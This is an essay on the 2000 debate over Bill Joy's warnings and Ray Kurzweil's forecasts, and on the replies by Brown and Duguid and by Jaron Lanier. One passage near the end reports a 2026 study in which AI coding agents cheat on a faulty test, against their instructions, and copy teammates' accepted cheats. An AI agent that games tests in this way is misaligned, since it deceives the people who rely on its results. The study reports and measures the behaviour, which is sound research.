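# Skeptics of Bill Joy's and Ray Kurzweil's forecasts in 2000: Brown and Duguid, Jaron Lanier and others

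## What did Joy and Kurzweil agree on in 2000?

In April 2000 the American magazine Wired published Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*. Joy was a cofounder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, and software he wrote as a student had grown into the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system. He warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (engineering matter at the scale of atoms and molecules) could end the human species, and he proposed that people stop pursuing some kinds of knowledge. The essay caused a stir partly because of Joy's standing. The reporter John Markoff (2000) noted when the issue came out that such warnings had usually come from social critics or from scientists outside the mainstream.

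Joy took much of his picture of the future from Ray Kurzweil, the inventor of the first reading machine for the blind. The two met in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998, after both had spoken at a technology conference. Kurzweil was telling the philosopher John Searle that technology would improve faster and faster and that people would become robots or fuse with them. Searle objected that robots could not be conscious. Joy had always considered such talk science fiction. He left with part of the manuscript of Kurzweil's next book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and felt that Kurzweil was understating the dangers. Kurzweil looked forward to this future and Joy did not, but they disagreed much less about whether it was coming.

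### Joy's argument

Joy's argument starts from Moore's law, the observed regular doubling of computing power for a given cost. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2000), in *One Half a Manifesto*, put the doubling time at about a year and a half. Joy had helped design three families of microprocessors, and until 1999 he expected physical limits to slow the doubling from about 2010. Then a physicist friend told him that circuits built from single molecules had become practical, and he concluded that the pace could hold for another thirty years. Doubling every eighteen months for thirty years gives twenty doublings, or a factor of just over a million, which matches Joy's forecast that machines in 2030 would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. He thought that was enough computing power to build what Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec had described, including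 an intelligent robot.

Joy thought self-replication, the ability of an organism, device or program to copy itself, set the new technologies apart from older dangerous ones, since a bomb explodes only once. Engineered organisms already copy themselves with the machinery of the cell. Nanotechnologists hoped to build "assemblers", molecular machines that could make almost any product cheaply, but an assembler that copied itself without limit might crowd out living things and destroy the biosphere (the "gray goo" problem). An intelligent robot might build improved copies of itself, which Joy considered a small step once the first one existed. He had spent 25 years working on computer networks, where runaway copying at worst disables a machine or a network, but in these three fields it could do physical damage.

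Joy argued that the new technologies would let a small group or a single person cause damage that once took a state, because knowledge alone would be enough. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons programs had tended to be large. His main fear about genetic engineering was that an army, a terrorist or a careless laboratory would release a designed plague. Companies were doing most of the work, for profit, through many small advances that each looked sensible, so there was no obvious point to stop.

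The other danger came from the machines themselves. Joy found the case for this in a passage Kurzweil had quoted in his book, and learned only when he turned the page that its author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. Kaczynski wrote that people would hand more and more decisions to machines because the machines decided better, until society grew too complex for humans to run and switching the machines off would amount to suicide. If a small elite kept control instead, it would no longer need everyone else. Joy considered Kaczynski criminally insane but saw some merit in his reasoning. In Moravec's blunter version, robot industries compete for matter, energy and space until humans can no longer afford to live.

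Joy did not himself estimate how likely all this was. He cited the philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk of human extinction at 30 percent or more, and Kurzweil, who gave humanity a better than even chance of surviving. Joy did not derive either estimate in his essay, and his argument depends far more on its chain of steps than on them.

### Relinquishment

Joy considered two alternatives before proposing relinquishment, which meant no longer pursuing certain kinds of knowledge and technology because they are too dangerous. The first was for humanity to spread into space, but he objected that most people would stay behind and that the dangers might follow those who left. The second was to build defenses, such as the "immune system" for the biosphere that the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler had proposed. Joy replied that such a shield might attack the biosphere it was meant to protect.

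Joy addressed the proposal to the whole species, and in practice to governments, companies and individual scientists and engineers. His model was the United States' unilateral decision to stop developing biological weapons. Such weapons take enormous effort to create, but a hostile state or terrorist group can easily copy them once they exist, so the country was safer without them. Treaties on biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993 followed the same reasoning. Joy admitted that his own case was harder because those agreements dealt mainly with military programs, while genetics, nanotechnology and robotics do not divide cleanly into military and commercial work.

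Verification would therefore require companies to open their work to inspection, presumably in exchange for new protections for their intellectual property. Joy wanted a system like the one for biological weapons, but on a scale nobody had tried, covering both physical facilities and online activity. He expected strong resistance over privacy and freedom of action. He also wanted scientists and engineers to adopt a code of conduct resembling the Hippocratic oath and to report violations even at great personal sacrifice.

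Joy never listed the lines of research he had in mind or said what body would choose them. He also seems to have had doubts about the scheme. In the essay he wrote that it was not too late to change course, though the last chance was approaching fast. But in a telephone interview with Markoff before publication, he doubted that anyone could rein in these advances in the commercial world.

### Kurzweil's forecast, and why he liked it

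Kurzweil's forecast extended beyond Moore's law to technology as a whole. He held that technological progress accelerates because each generation of tools helps to build the next, and he called this the law of accelerating returns. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he estimated that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade. He argued that people misjudge the future because they assume the present rate of progress will continue.

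He liked to illustrate the point with a panel discussion at which a Nobel laureate had dismissed Joy's fears: self-replicating machines at the nanoscale were a hundred years away. Kurzweil accepted the hundred years as a measure of the work involved and answered that it would take about twenty-five. The sum comes out if one counts each decade at the speed it reaches by its end. The first decade then brings 20 years of progress at the old rate, the second brings 40, and half of the third brings another 40. Carried on for a whole century, the same count gives a little over 20,000 years of progress, which is the figure Kurzweil gave for the twenty-first century. (A smooth curve gives nearer 15,000, which would hardly trouble him.)

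This process ends in the singularity. Kurzweil used the word in more than one way, but in *One Half of an Argument* (2001) he settled on the time when nonbiological intelligence dominates biological intelligence. He thought a machine that reached human-level intelligence would soon surpass it, because machines work faster, remember more accurately and can share what they learn by copying it.

Kurzweil was hopeful partly for practical reasons. In *The Story of the 21st Century*, a 2000 interview with Rebecca Zacks, he predicted that within ten years bioengineering would be adding at least a year to human life spans every year, and that nanotechnology would eventually make almost any physical thing people wanted. He also wrote in *Promise and Peril* (2000) that two centuries earlier nearly everyone had lived a short, poor and precarious life, and that few people in 2000 would want to return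 to it.

The deeper reason was that Kurzweil did not see the machines as alien to humanity. He expected that they would derive from human design, that people would merge with them, and that the resulting civilization would still be human. He regarded evolution, with technology as its latest stage, as a movement toward more intelligence, creativity, beauty and love, and he was willing to call that direction spiritual. Joy found this the least convincing part. He thought that a person copied into a machine would probably not be human in any sense we understand, and that the robots would not be our children.

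Kurzweil still took the risk of accidents and malice seriously. He told Zacks that an ordinary bioengineering laboratory already had the means to make a pathogen more destructive than an atomic weapon, and he compared runaway nanotechnology to a cancer. He said he had helped alert Joy to these dangers, and that in public debates he usually ended up defending Joy against people who thought the technologies were impossible.

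### The shared premises

Under the quarrel between optimist and pessimist lay three premises that both men accepted, with some reservations:

1. Technology follows its own path, and society can do little to steer it.
2. Growth in computing power will yield machines as intelligent as people.
3. Such machines could take humanity's place.

Joy and Kurzweil both described technology as hard to steer, but with reservations. Joy wrote that humanity was entering the century with "no plan, no control, no brakes". Kurzweil told Zacks that stopping the development of more intelligent machines would mean repealing capitalism, and he called nanotechnology the inevitable result of a long trend toward making things smaller. Yet Joy's proposal of relinquishment makes sense only if people can still choose, and Kurzweil also insisted that no particular story of the twenty-first century was inevitable. Joy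 probably thought society could still stop some technologies, but only by an effort it had never made before, while Kurzweil probably thought it could guide how people used them but not whether they arrived. Critics called the stronger view technological determinism, the belief that technology determines social outcomes, so that one can predict the future from the technology alone. In *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid found this belief behind both the euphoria and the gloom about technology.

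Neither man thought that fast chips alone would produce intelligent machines. Kurzweil expected the software to come from studying the human brain and copying its methods. Joy had struggled with unreliable software for his whole career and had never felt that he was designing an intelligent machine, but the prospect of human-level computing power by about 2030 changed his mind. He expected the future to go badly partly because software was so unreliable. Lanier, who had much the same experience with software, would see its unreliability as a reason to doubt that this future would arrive.

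Joy and Kurzweil meant different things by machines taking humanity's place. Joy meant extinction, or at least the loss of whatever makes us human. Kurzweil meant that biological intelligence would survive but no longer be the most advanced kind. He even expected the new intelligences to use a trivial part of their powers to serve people who chose to stay as they were.

### Two kinds of critic

Many of Joy's critics disputed his remedy but not his forecast. Kurzweil was the clearest example. He argued that giving up a whole field such as nanotechnology would drive it underground, where only the least responsible people would have the expertise, and would deprive the sick of future treatments. It was also hard to see how this could work, since nanotechnology consisted of a great many projects with different aims. He accepted "fine-grained" relinquishment instead. One example was a guideline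 proposed by Drexler's Foresight Institute, under which nanotechnologists would not build devices able to copy themselves in a natural environment. Another was a design in which such devices would have to fetch their copying instructions from a secure central server. The philosopher Max More also called Joy's thinking about the remedy unrealistic, in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000).

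Joy and Kurzweil agreed on what was feasible, but a smaller group of skeptics rejected that view. The MIT computer scientist Michael Dertouzos also opposed relinquishment, and argued that faster chips would not necessarily become smarter, according to the excerpts in the Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*. In *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, Kurzweil sided with Dertouzos against broad relinquishment and with Joy on feasibility.

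Brown, Duguid and Lanier made the fullest objections to the premises. Brown was chief scientist of Xerox and director of its Palo Alto Research Center, where Drexler and a fellow nanotechnologist, Ralph Merkle, had run computer simulations of molecular devices and other researchers worked on robots that could change shape. Duguid studied the social side of technology at the University of California, Berkeley, and advised the same center. He and Brown argued that the forecasts left society out. Lanier, a computer scientist, musician and pioneer of virtual reality, argued that the forecasters mistook faster hardware for better software and that their forecasts rested on an ideology.

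The main exchanges took a little over a year:

- April 2000: Joy's essay appears in Wired.
- 13 April 2000: Brown and Duguid answer him in the magazine The Industry Standard with *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*. Their longer version follows in 2001.
- September 2000: Lanier publishes his manifesto on Edge, a website where scientists and other writers debate one another's essays.
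- 23 October 2000: Kurzweil answers Joy in the magazine Interactive Week.
- December 2000: Lanier's manifesto runs in Wired, as the Los Angeles Times later recounted in *Jaron Lanier*.
- July 2001: Kurzweil answers Lanier on Edge.

The surviving Edge page for Lanier's manifesto is dated 10 November 2000, but two sources support the September date. Kurzweil quotes a comment on the manifesto by the roboticist Rodney Brooks from 25 September, and a reprint on Kurzweil's website, *Excerpts from "One Half of a Manifesto"*, gives September as the month of first publication.

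## Can society slow a dangerous technology? Brown and Duguid's answer

Brown and Duguid agreed with Joy that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics deserved serious thought, but they complained that he had left out the governments, courts, markets, professions and protest movements that would act on these technologies. Joy saw a juggernaut heading for society and could find no controls on it, and they replied that the controls lay in society itself.

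Their April 2000 article makes this case in a few pages. The 2001 version adds history, figures and a long discussion of self-replication, the danger that worried Joy most and that the article had barely addressed.

### Tunnel vision

Brown and Duguid use "tunnel vision" to mean forecasting that looks at a technology and leaves out the society around it. Such forecasters tend to count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", treating the remaining steps as trivial once someone has taken the first. Brown and Duguid found three such jumps in Joy's essay, from genetic engineering to a "white plague", from computer simulations of molecular machines to molecular machines out of control, and from self-copying peptides (short chains of amino acids) to a robot species. The last charge is a little unfair, because Joy cited the peptides only to suggest that self-replication might be more common in nature, and so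 harder to control, than people had thought.

The longer version adds "endism", the habit of predicting that a new technology will end some old institution. Futurists had predicted the end of the book, the city, the business corporation and the nation-state, and Brown and Duguid called a future that no longer needs people the ultimate example. They blamed this habit partly on what they called "6-D" lenses, after six favorite words of futurology that begin with "de-" or "di-", such as decentralization and disintermediation. Each word describes a real trend, but anyone who considers one trend by itself soon predicts the end of something. The people who built communications technology, for instance, kept crowding into Silicon Valley even though cheap communication seemed likely to bring the death of distance.

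Brown and Duguid also used statistics to test an expectation many people had held, that the internet would let workers leave the office and work for themselves. Between 1994 and 1999, as Americans went online in large numbers, self-employment outside farming fell, the first five-year fall since 1960.

Brown and Duguid argue that euphoria and gloom about technology share the same technological determinism and differ only in whether the forecaster likes the result. That would explain how Wired, after cheering on everything digital for most of a decade, could switch to Joy's alarm without first taking a more moderate view.

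Brown and Duguid's alternative was coevolution, the view that technology and society shape each other as both change. Governments, courts and markets redirected the printing press and the railroad even as those technologies transformed societies. Brown and Duguid acknowledged that the scholarly literature on coevolution was already vast. In their view, it meant that nobody could predict the future from the technology alone, but it did not guarantee that the future would be safe.

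### Nuclear power and Malthus

Brown and Duguid's main historical example was nuclear power. In 1940 the Caltech physicist R. M. Langer told magazine readers that uranium would heat and light their homes, and that a nuclear plant the size of a typewriter would power their cars. He admitted that nobody had worked any of this out, but thought only details remained. As late as 1974, after the oil crisis, experts were forecasting some 4,000 nuclear power plants in the United States by the end of the century. There were about 100 when Brown and Duguid wrote.

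Brown and Duguid attributed the shortfall to forces that the forecasters had ignored: protest, regulation, worried neighbors, treaties, tight budgets, unforeseen technical trouble and the interests of coal and gas producers. They did not estimate how much each one mattered. If cost was the main reason, the example is weaker evidence that society can stop something it fears. Langer's colleague Robert Oppenheimer wrote in 1945 that cars and airplanes would not run on nuclear power, presumably based on the physics.

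The second example is Thomas Malthus's eighteenth-century argument that population would outrun food. If population doubles every 25 years while food, starting from one unit, grows by one unit in the same time, then after two centuries, or eight such periods, population has grown by a factor of 2⁸, or 256, and food by a factor of 1 + 8, or nine. By 2000 the world's population had grown about sixfold, or roughly two and a half doublings instead of eight. Brown and Duguid explained that farming had become far more productive and that people who moved to cities had smaller families.

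In a passage that Brown and Duguid quote in a note, Malthus wrote that necessity would hold population down to what the food supply allowed, so he did not literally expect 256 times as many people. His ninefold figure for food may not have been far off, if food production roughly kept pace with a sixfold population. His mistake was to expect people to have as many children as they could feed. That people chose to have fewer supports the case for coevolution, but it does little to answer Joy's fears, because a virus cannot choose to reproduce less.

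### Crops, molecular machines and robots

Brown and Duguid thought genetic engineering was the clearest case of society slowing a technology. In early 1999 modified crops had looked unstoppable. A year later the agricultural company Monsanto had suspended research on sterile seeds, and the grain trader Cargill faced protests over its patents. By 2001 farmers were uprooting crops for fear that buyers would reject them. Brown and Duguid reported that Aventis CropScience had earned less than $1 million from licensing StarLink, a modified corn, and was spending hundreds of millions to deal with StarLink contamination.

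This shows that the public can hurt a company that needs customers, but a consumer boycott cannot restrain the armies, terrorists and careless laboratories that Joy feared.

On nanotechnology, Brown and Duguid objected to the speed of the extrapolation. Simulations at Xerox's research center had shown that molecular devices were possible in theory, but nobody had worked out how to get from theory to a working system. Brown and Duguid still advised planners to consult the public early, given what had happened to the seed companies.

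To Brown and Duguid, robots seemed even further off. Software agents were good at gathering and sorting data but poor at anything that required judgment or tact, so they would complement people more than compete with them. Machines could not learn in any significant way, and computer science was almost as far as ever from matching the common sense, language or social skills of a five-year-old. Above all, robots had no social existence, which Brown and Duguid believed was the source of human speech, learning and common sense. Artificial life would remain a metaphor for society, rather than a threat to it, at least until machines could do things like hold a debate, get through a committee meeting or pass a law.

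Brown and Duguid found support at Humanoids 2000, a robotics conference at MIT. The organizers asked experts to rate, from zero to five, the possibility that robots would eventually displace human beings, and the collective answer was zero. That answer was very confident, since the question set no time limit. Brown and Duguid also gave this forecast a lot of weight, which is odd because they had just spent several pages on how badly technologists forecast.

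### Replication and its surroundings

Brown and Duguid's most direct answer to Joy is that a self-replicating technology needs materials, energy and freedom from whatever would destroy it, so people who control its surroundings can limit its spread. They gave the example of a tropical seaweed that had escaped from aquariums and was smothering the sea floor off France and California. It spread because it had found a hospitable niche without predators, and because the native seaweeds could not organize against it. People can organize, and have fought infection with sanitary codes, disease reporting and a social norm against spitting. Computer users can also always disconnect from a network.

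Artificial replicators ought to be easier to contain than seaweed. Ralph Merkle, who had helped run the Xerox simulations, said that such systems worked only in carefully controlled artificial environments. Designing one that could survive outside and adapt like a living thing would be much harder than designing one that could only copy itself. Brown and Duguid concluded that any such machine would start out weak and dependent on surroundings that people could change or remove.

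This is a good argument about machines, at least early ones. It is much weaker for germs, which already thrive in the open and whose environment is the human body. Brown and Duguid pointed out that a virus that kills too efficiently destroys its own host and so cannot last. But someone who designs a plague as a weapon may not care whether the virus lasts. They accepted that releasing a dangerous organism would be grave, and that trying to clean up an environment can do great harm, as the pesticide DDT did. But they argued that destroying part of a society is very different from destroying all of it, and that containing a threat would probably be easier than carrying it that far.

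The nuclear example has a similar limit. A power station is huge, expensive and fixed in one place, so it has neighbors who can object and an owner whom a regulator can fine. Joy was worried about knowledge, which anyone can copy. Some of the opposition to nuclear power also came only after accidents, from people living near Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. Society could learn from those accidents because it survived them, but Joy argued that certain kinds of accident with replicating assemblers must not happen even once.

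Brown and Duguid ultimately wanted new institutions. They drew on the political scientist Robert Putnam's account of the United States around 1900, when industrial upheaval was followed by antitrust law, the American Red Cross, the NAACP and many other new institutions. The atomic age had likewise produced the Atomic Energy Commission and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Brown and Duguid added that institutions are useful partly because their slowness helps when speed is the problem. They mentioned existing safety guidelines for genetic research and nanotechnology, but did not describe the new institutions they wanted or say who should found them.

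### Were they fair to Joy?

Brown and Duguid described Joy's remedy as principled individuals refusing to work on dangerous technologies, and called it weak in comparison with the threat. They left out the inspection system Joy proposed, which would have been a radically new institution, so the two sides were closer than Brown and Duguid made them seem. They could have made a better objection by applying their own warning, that exaggerated threats make civil liberties look expendable, to Joy's inspections, which would have reduced people's privacy.

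Brown and Duguid also argued that a warning can prevent what it predicts. In the April article they said that Malthus and H. G. Wells had helped avert the disasters they foresaw, because an alarmed society acts. If so, the absence of a disaster does not show that the alarm was foolish, since the alarm may have prevented it. They partly conceded this at the end of the longer version, where they hoped that Joy would be proved wrong and said that he would then have been all the more right to raise the alarm.

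So the argument supports Joy's decision to speak out. It counts only against the idea that the future was already fixed, which Joy did not believe. Malthus's warning, though, is a poor example of a useful one. According to the 2001 version, better farming and city life averted the disaster he predicted, while his warning helped to justify the harsh Poor Laws of the nineteenth century.

### The record since 2001

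Genetically modified crops recovered from the setbacks of 2000. Farmers in the United States, Brazil and Argentina now grow them on a vast scale, and most of India's cotton is modified. The European Union grows almost none but imports a good deal as animal feed. Social resistance thus kept limiting the technology in some places but weakened in others. This does not refute Brown and Duguid, who had said only that the industry would have to win people over, but the collapse they described was partly temporary.

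Their comparison with a five-year-old was reasonable for computers in 2001 but a poor guide to the next 25 years. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 AI models 544 elementary questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. Those five averaged 85.8 percent when a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question. The selection of questions also worked against the models, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had already answered it incorrectly.

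The remaining trouble is mostly with sight, which accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, accuracy at counting ranged from 4.6 to 27.5 percent. Results were better in *FlowBench* (2026), a test of spatial judgment. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was more accurate than people in every category of its real-world questions, though people still beat all the base models on simulated ones. On text, SimpleBench, a set of everyday reasoning puzzles and trick questions, has struck out its statement that ordinary people outscore every model tested. Its human score of 83.7 percent came from only nine people. None of these tests covers how a small child learns or gets along with others, but the gap Brown and Duguid described in language and common sense has largely closed.

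The claim that machines lack a social existence has also become harder to defend. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little human direction) working on programming problems. Each problem had one faulty test that an agent could pass only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. Agents working alone cheated 7 percent of the time. In teams that shared a record of their work, 94 percent of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 percent of those that had seen only honest work.

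Vaid compares this to the way people follow what a group seems to tolerate. The paper also considers a more mundane explanation, that the teammate's code showed the agents how to pass a test that honest code always failed. Both probably played a part, because agents copied the same cheat less often when the record marked it as rejected. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 behaved differently, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

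These agents shared a file of code but did not pass laws, so they formed only a limited kind of society. Still, they influenced one another, which Brown and Duguid did not expect machines to do for a long time. The experiments also bear on their hope that networks that spread a threat will also spread the cure. In networks of 256 agents, warnings from honest agents held cheating to 12 percent after three rounds, compared with 30 percent without warnings. Catching cheats was less effective. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172, yet 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected.

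Governments have meanwhile shown that they can both slow AI and ease restrictions on it. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* described the episode that October. The European Union, by contrast, postponed its AI Act's duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028, through an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

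The American case is good evidence that people can stop a technology even after companies have started selling it, but it depended on there being one company to give orders to. Joy feared something much closer to a model whose files thousands of people have already downloaded, which no government could recall. Coevolution also has a weakness as a forecasting tool, because it fits the European delay just as well as the American withdrawal. A forecaster can use it to predict that society will affect a technology, but not in which direction.

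The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the most prominent recent argument along Brown and Duguid's lines in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They rejected both utopian and dystopian visions of AI for treating it as something like a separate species. They expected AI to spread slowly wherever mistakes could do serious harm. Hospitals and courts, for example, still mostly used decades-old statistical methods to make predictions about individuals.

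The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that the boldest users, not the most careful ones, set the pace. Hospitals may take years to approve a prediction tool, but one study found that 76 percent of doctors were using ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without going through any institution. It also argues that the users who matter most are the AI companies themselves, which face little regulation and can use their own models to speed up their research. This is a serious problem for Brown and Duguid too, since most of the restraints they describe act on a technology after it has left the laboratory.

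Narayanan and Kapoor have moved some way toward this objection without giving up their view. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expect the speed of human and organizational change to limit how fast AI transforms society, and they want serious reform of institutions. But in *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says the framework holds "unless and until" the pattern breaks, for example if AI systems begin to improve themselves in a runaway loop.

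## Do faster computers lead to intelligent machines? Lanier's argument from bad software

In 2000, Lanier doubted that machines would ever start improving themselves in a runaway loop. Someone would first have to write the software to start it, and he thought people had given no evidence that they could. He agreed with Joy and Kurzweil that computers would keep getting faster, and he expected one a million times as fast as his own to be a cheap consumer product in about thirty years, but he disagreed with them about what such a machine could do.

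In his manifesto, Lanier listed six beliefs he found among his colleagues. The first four concern information, minds, experience and evolution. The fifth is that Moore's law will improve the quality of information systems as well as their speed and size. The sixth is that biology and physics will merge with computer science, making living things and matter as easy to change as software, and that computers will then overwhelm people, perhaps around 2020.

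Lanier's technical objection was that the forecasters had confused ideal computers with real ones. He asked readers to judge it separately from his philosophical objections. That is reasonable, since someone could believe that people are just information processors and still doubt that programmers will ever build a machine that matches them.

### Why software lags behind hardware

Lanier called the state of software the "Great Shame of computer science". He had hated Unix in the 1970s, and in 2000 investors had high hopes for Linux, which he considered the same primitive system under a new name. Programs seemed to grow slower and more bloated as fast as chips improved. He admitted some exceptions, including speech recognition, translation and larger databases.

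Lanier's everyday example was a program that indexed the files on his laptop so that he could search them. Around 1990 this took an hour. Ten years later it had to run overnight, even though the laptop he was using was faster and had more capacity.

Part of Lanier's explanation was that with many algorithms, doubling the input more than doubles the work. If the work grows with the square of the amount of data, doubling the data quadruples the work, so a computer twice as fast still takes twice as long. A computer a million times as fast can handle only a thousand times as much data in the same time. With some algorithms, each extra item doubles the work, so a millionfold speedup allows only about twenty more items.

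Indexing is probably not the best example of this, because the work grows only slightly faster than the amount of text. Lanier's second explanation, that the parts of a system improve at different rates, fits indexing better. The capacity of disks had grown faster than the speed of their connections. If a disk holds eight times as much and its connection is only twice as fast, reading the whole disk takes four times as long, however fast the processor is.

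Another problem was brittleness, Lanier's term for software's tendency to break at a small fault when it should bend. Large programs contain a lot of old code written for other purposes, and small incompatibilities between the pieces multiply as a program grows. This leads to lock-in, where an early design persists because people have built too much on it to change it. Lanier thought Moore's law made both problems worse. Companies rushed out new versions to take advantage of faster chips, and hurried programmers took shortcuts that caused problems for later programmers.

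Some of his colleagues hoped to get around these problems by finding one part of a system that could change quickly, then waiting for computers to get faster under Moore's law. A neural network (a program that learns by adjusting the connections between many simple units) running on Linux might grow huge and one day have an insight and rewrite its own operating system. Lanier replied that in every known case, a part that can change fast cannot change very much. Germs, for example, soon become resistant to a new drug but would take a very long time to evolve into owls.

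Others hoped that software would evolve. Lanier enjoyed doing such research himself, but he said that more than a decade of it had produced only isolated successes and had not improved software in general. He thought natural evolution was good at optimizing but bad at strategy, which might explain why it had produced feet, fins and claws but never a wheel.

Lanier did not rule out intelligent machines. He said he saw no evidence that Moore's law could overcome these problems "without additional unforeseen intellectual achievements". He left open whether bad software came from human error or from the nature of software itself. His position is therefore more modest than his tone. It is also harder to refute, because he did not say what would count as such an achievement.

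### Helpdesks and nanobots

If hardware kept improving and software stayed mediocre, Lanier expected a "planet of helpdesks", where almost everyone would spend their efforts looking after computers. He had argued elsewhere that this would be a fine way to achieve full employment.

Lanier expected the same trouble in biotechnology. Each laboratory built its databases and models as if the world would conform to them, and tired researchers had to transfer the data between them. Anyone might be able to alter DNA in principle, but designing a particular change and checking it thoroughly would remain slow and expensive. He concluded that bad software was humanity's best protection against the cheap designer plague that Joy feared. He himself feared that only the rich would be able to afford the benefits of biotechnology.

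He also saw three likely outcomes if tiny robots did spread everywhere:

- They run old software, such as Linux.
- They evolve as slowly as natural organisms, and so do little for millions of years.
- They do new things soon, but depend on humans.

In every case, he wrote, people would remain in control.

Lanier's argument is less comforting than he made it sound, because it is much stronger against superintelligent robots than against self-replication. Joy's runaway assembler would need only one program that worked well enough to copy itself. Natural evolution can also be fast, as Lanier's own example of drug-resistant germs shows.

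### Are the curves real?

In November 2000 Lanier and Kurzweil spoke one after the other at an event in Atlanta, where Kurzweil presented a series of exponential curves as a countdown to the singularity. One ran from early forms of life to modern technology, and another extended Moore's law back to mechanical calculators. Lanier (2000), in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*, asked whether Kurzweil was choosing points that fit the curves he wanted to find. A pessimist could start with Sputnik, continue through Apollo and the space shuttle to the recent failed missions to Mars, and "prove" that space exploration was coming to an end.

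Lanier accepted that exponential growth happens but thought it was usually local and temporary. He gave the example of dinosaurs, which had grown larger in a kind of arms race. A "Kurzweilosaurus" might have predicted that its descendants would soon be tall enough to touch the moon. In 1966 Time magazine had predicted that by 2000 automation would free Americans from working for a living, and that each would receive a check worth $30,000 to $40,000 a year in 1966 money. Technology and productivity kept growing exponentially, but the leisure never came. Lanier suggested several reasons, including public rejection of nuclear power, lock-in to cars and freeways, population growth, inequality and an entrenched work ethic.

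The Time example is Lanier's best, because the trend continued and the forecast still failed. Here he is close to Brown and Duguid, who also thought that you can't predict from a trend in technology what society will do with it. The dinosaurs are a weaker example. Kurzweil replied in July 2001 that being bigger is only sometimes an advantage, while more computing for the same money always is.

Kurzweil also answered the charge that he had picked his data points. He argued that each computing technology follows an S-curve, with slow growth, then very fast growth, then a leveling off as it nears its limits. Those limits push engineers to find a replacement, which starts a new S-curve, and the whole series stays exponential. Computing had already gone through electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, and he expected three-dimensional circuits to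 come next. He pointed out that no machine from 1901 offered better value than one from 2001. This is a good defense of his past data, but four successful replacements are fairly thin evidence that the next one will always arrive in time.

### Kurzweil on software

Kurzweil thought Lanier suffered from "engineer's pessimism", the inability of people deep in a hard problem to see how quickly their field is moving. In 1985 biochemists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the human genome, so a plan to finish in fifteen years seemed absurd to them. But if output doubles every year, the total passes ten thousand times the first year's output during the fourteenth year.

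He denied that complex software has to be brittle. Programs were already landing airplanes and monitoring hospital patients, and he knew of no crash that landing software had caused. But Lanier had already written that people could approximate reliable software, though only at great expense, and people do spend a great deal to make airplane and hospital software reliable.

Kurzweil's other example was speech recognition. In 1985 a $5,000 package recognized 1,000 words and needed three hours of training, and in 2001 a $50 package recognized 100,000 words and needed five minutes. The number of words per dollar rose by a factor of ten thousand, but faster processors presumably account for some of the gain, and Lanier had already named speech recognition as an exception.

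Kurzweil then estimated that, for software as a whole, programmers' productivity doubled about every six years, while computing power for a given price doubled about every year. At those rates, productivity doubles five times in thirty years and grows by a factor of 32. Computing power doubles thirty times and grows by a factor of about a billion, which is more than thirty million times as much.

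This concedes most of what Lanier said about programmers. A billionfold improvement in hardware would help little if people had to write out human intelligence line by line, but Kurzweil did not expect them to do that. The real disagreement was over whether computing power could be turned into intelligence without a matching amount of programming.

Kurzweil complained that Lanier had ignored his main proposal, which was to copy the methods of the human brain. The researcher Lloyd Watts had already built working models of more than a dozen brain regions involved in hearing, and Kurzweil expected detailed models of all the brain's several hundred regions within thirty years. He also pointed to "self-organizing" methods such as neural networks, which can behave in complex ways that their designers did not specify. He estimated that the human genome contains only about 23 million bytes of useful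 information, less than Microsoft Word, yet it produces a brain with 100 trillion connections. In his view, this is possible because the genome only sets up the process, and chance and experience then shape the connections.

Kurzweil also used the brain to answer Lanier's point about algorithms. Whatever methods the brain uses, they run in real time on connections at least ten million times slower than electronic circuits, so some workable method must exist. This is a strong argument that a machine could be intelligent, but we can't tell from it how long people will take to find the method.

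Lanier had said that Kurzweil expected the great change around 2020 and the singularity around 2025. Kurzweil corrected him, saying he expected $1,000 to buy enough hardware to match the brain by 2020, the software to follow around 2030, and the singularity to come perhaps between 2040 and 2050. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) reports that he later predicted that in 2029 a machine would be able to do everything a person can, and that the singularity would come in 2045. It also reports that Kurzweil put the accuracy of his own forecasts at 86 percent, though some independent estimates were much lower.

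### Other replies

The historian of technology George Dyson agreed with Lanier that software was bad but drew the opposite conclusion. McCarty (2000), in *cybernetic totalism, creative error and Sirens' voices*, reprinted most of his reply. Dyson noted that the mathematician John von Neumann had shown how to build reliable systems from unreliable parts, and argued that it doesn't matter whether the faults are in the hardware or the code. He thought bad code might even bring the digital world to life, by pushing it toward the fault-tolerant methods that molecules use to find one another in a cell. In his view, this should reassure people who love technology and unsettle those who fear it.

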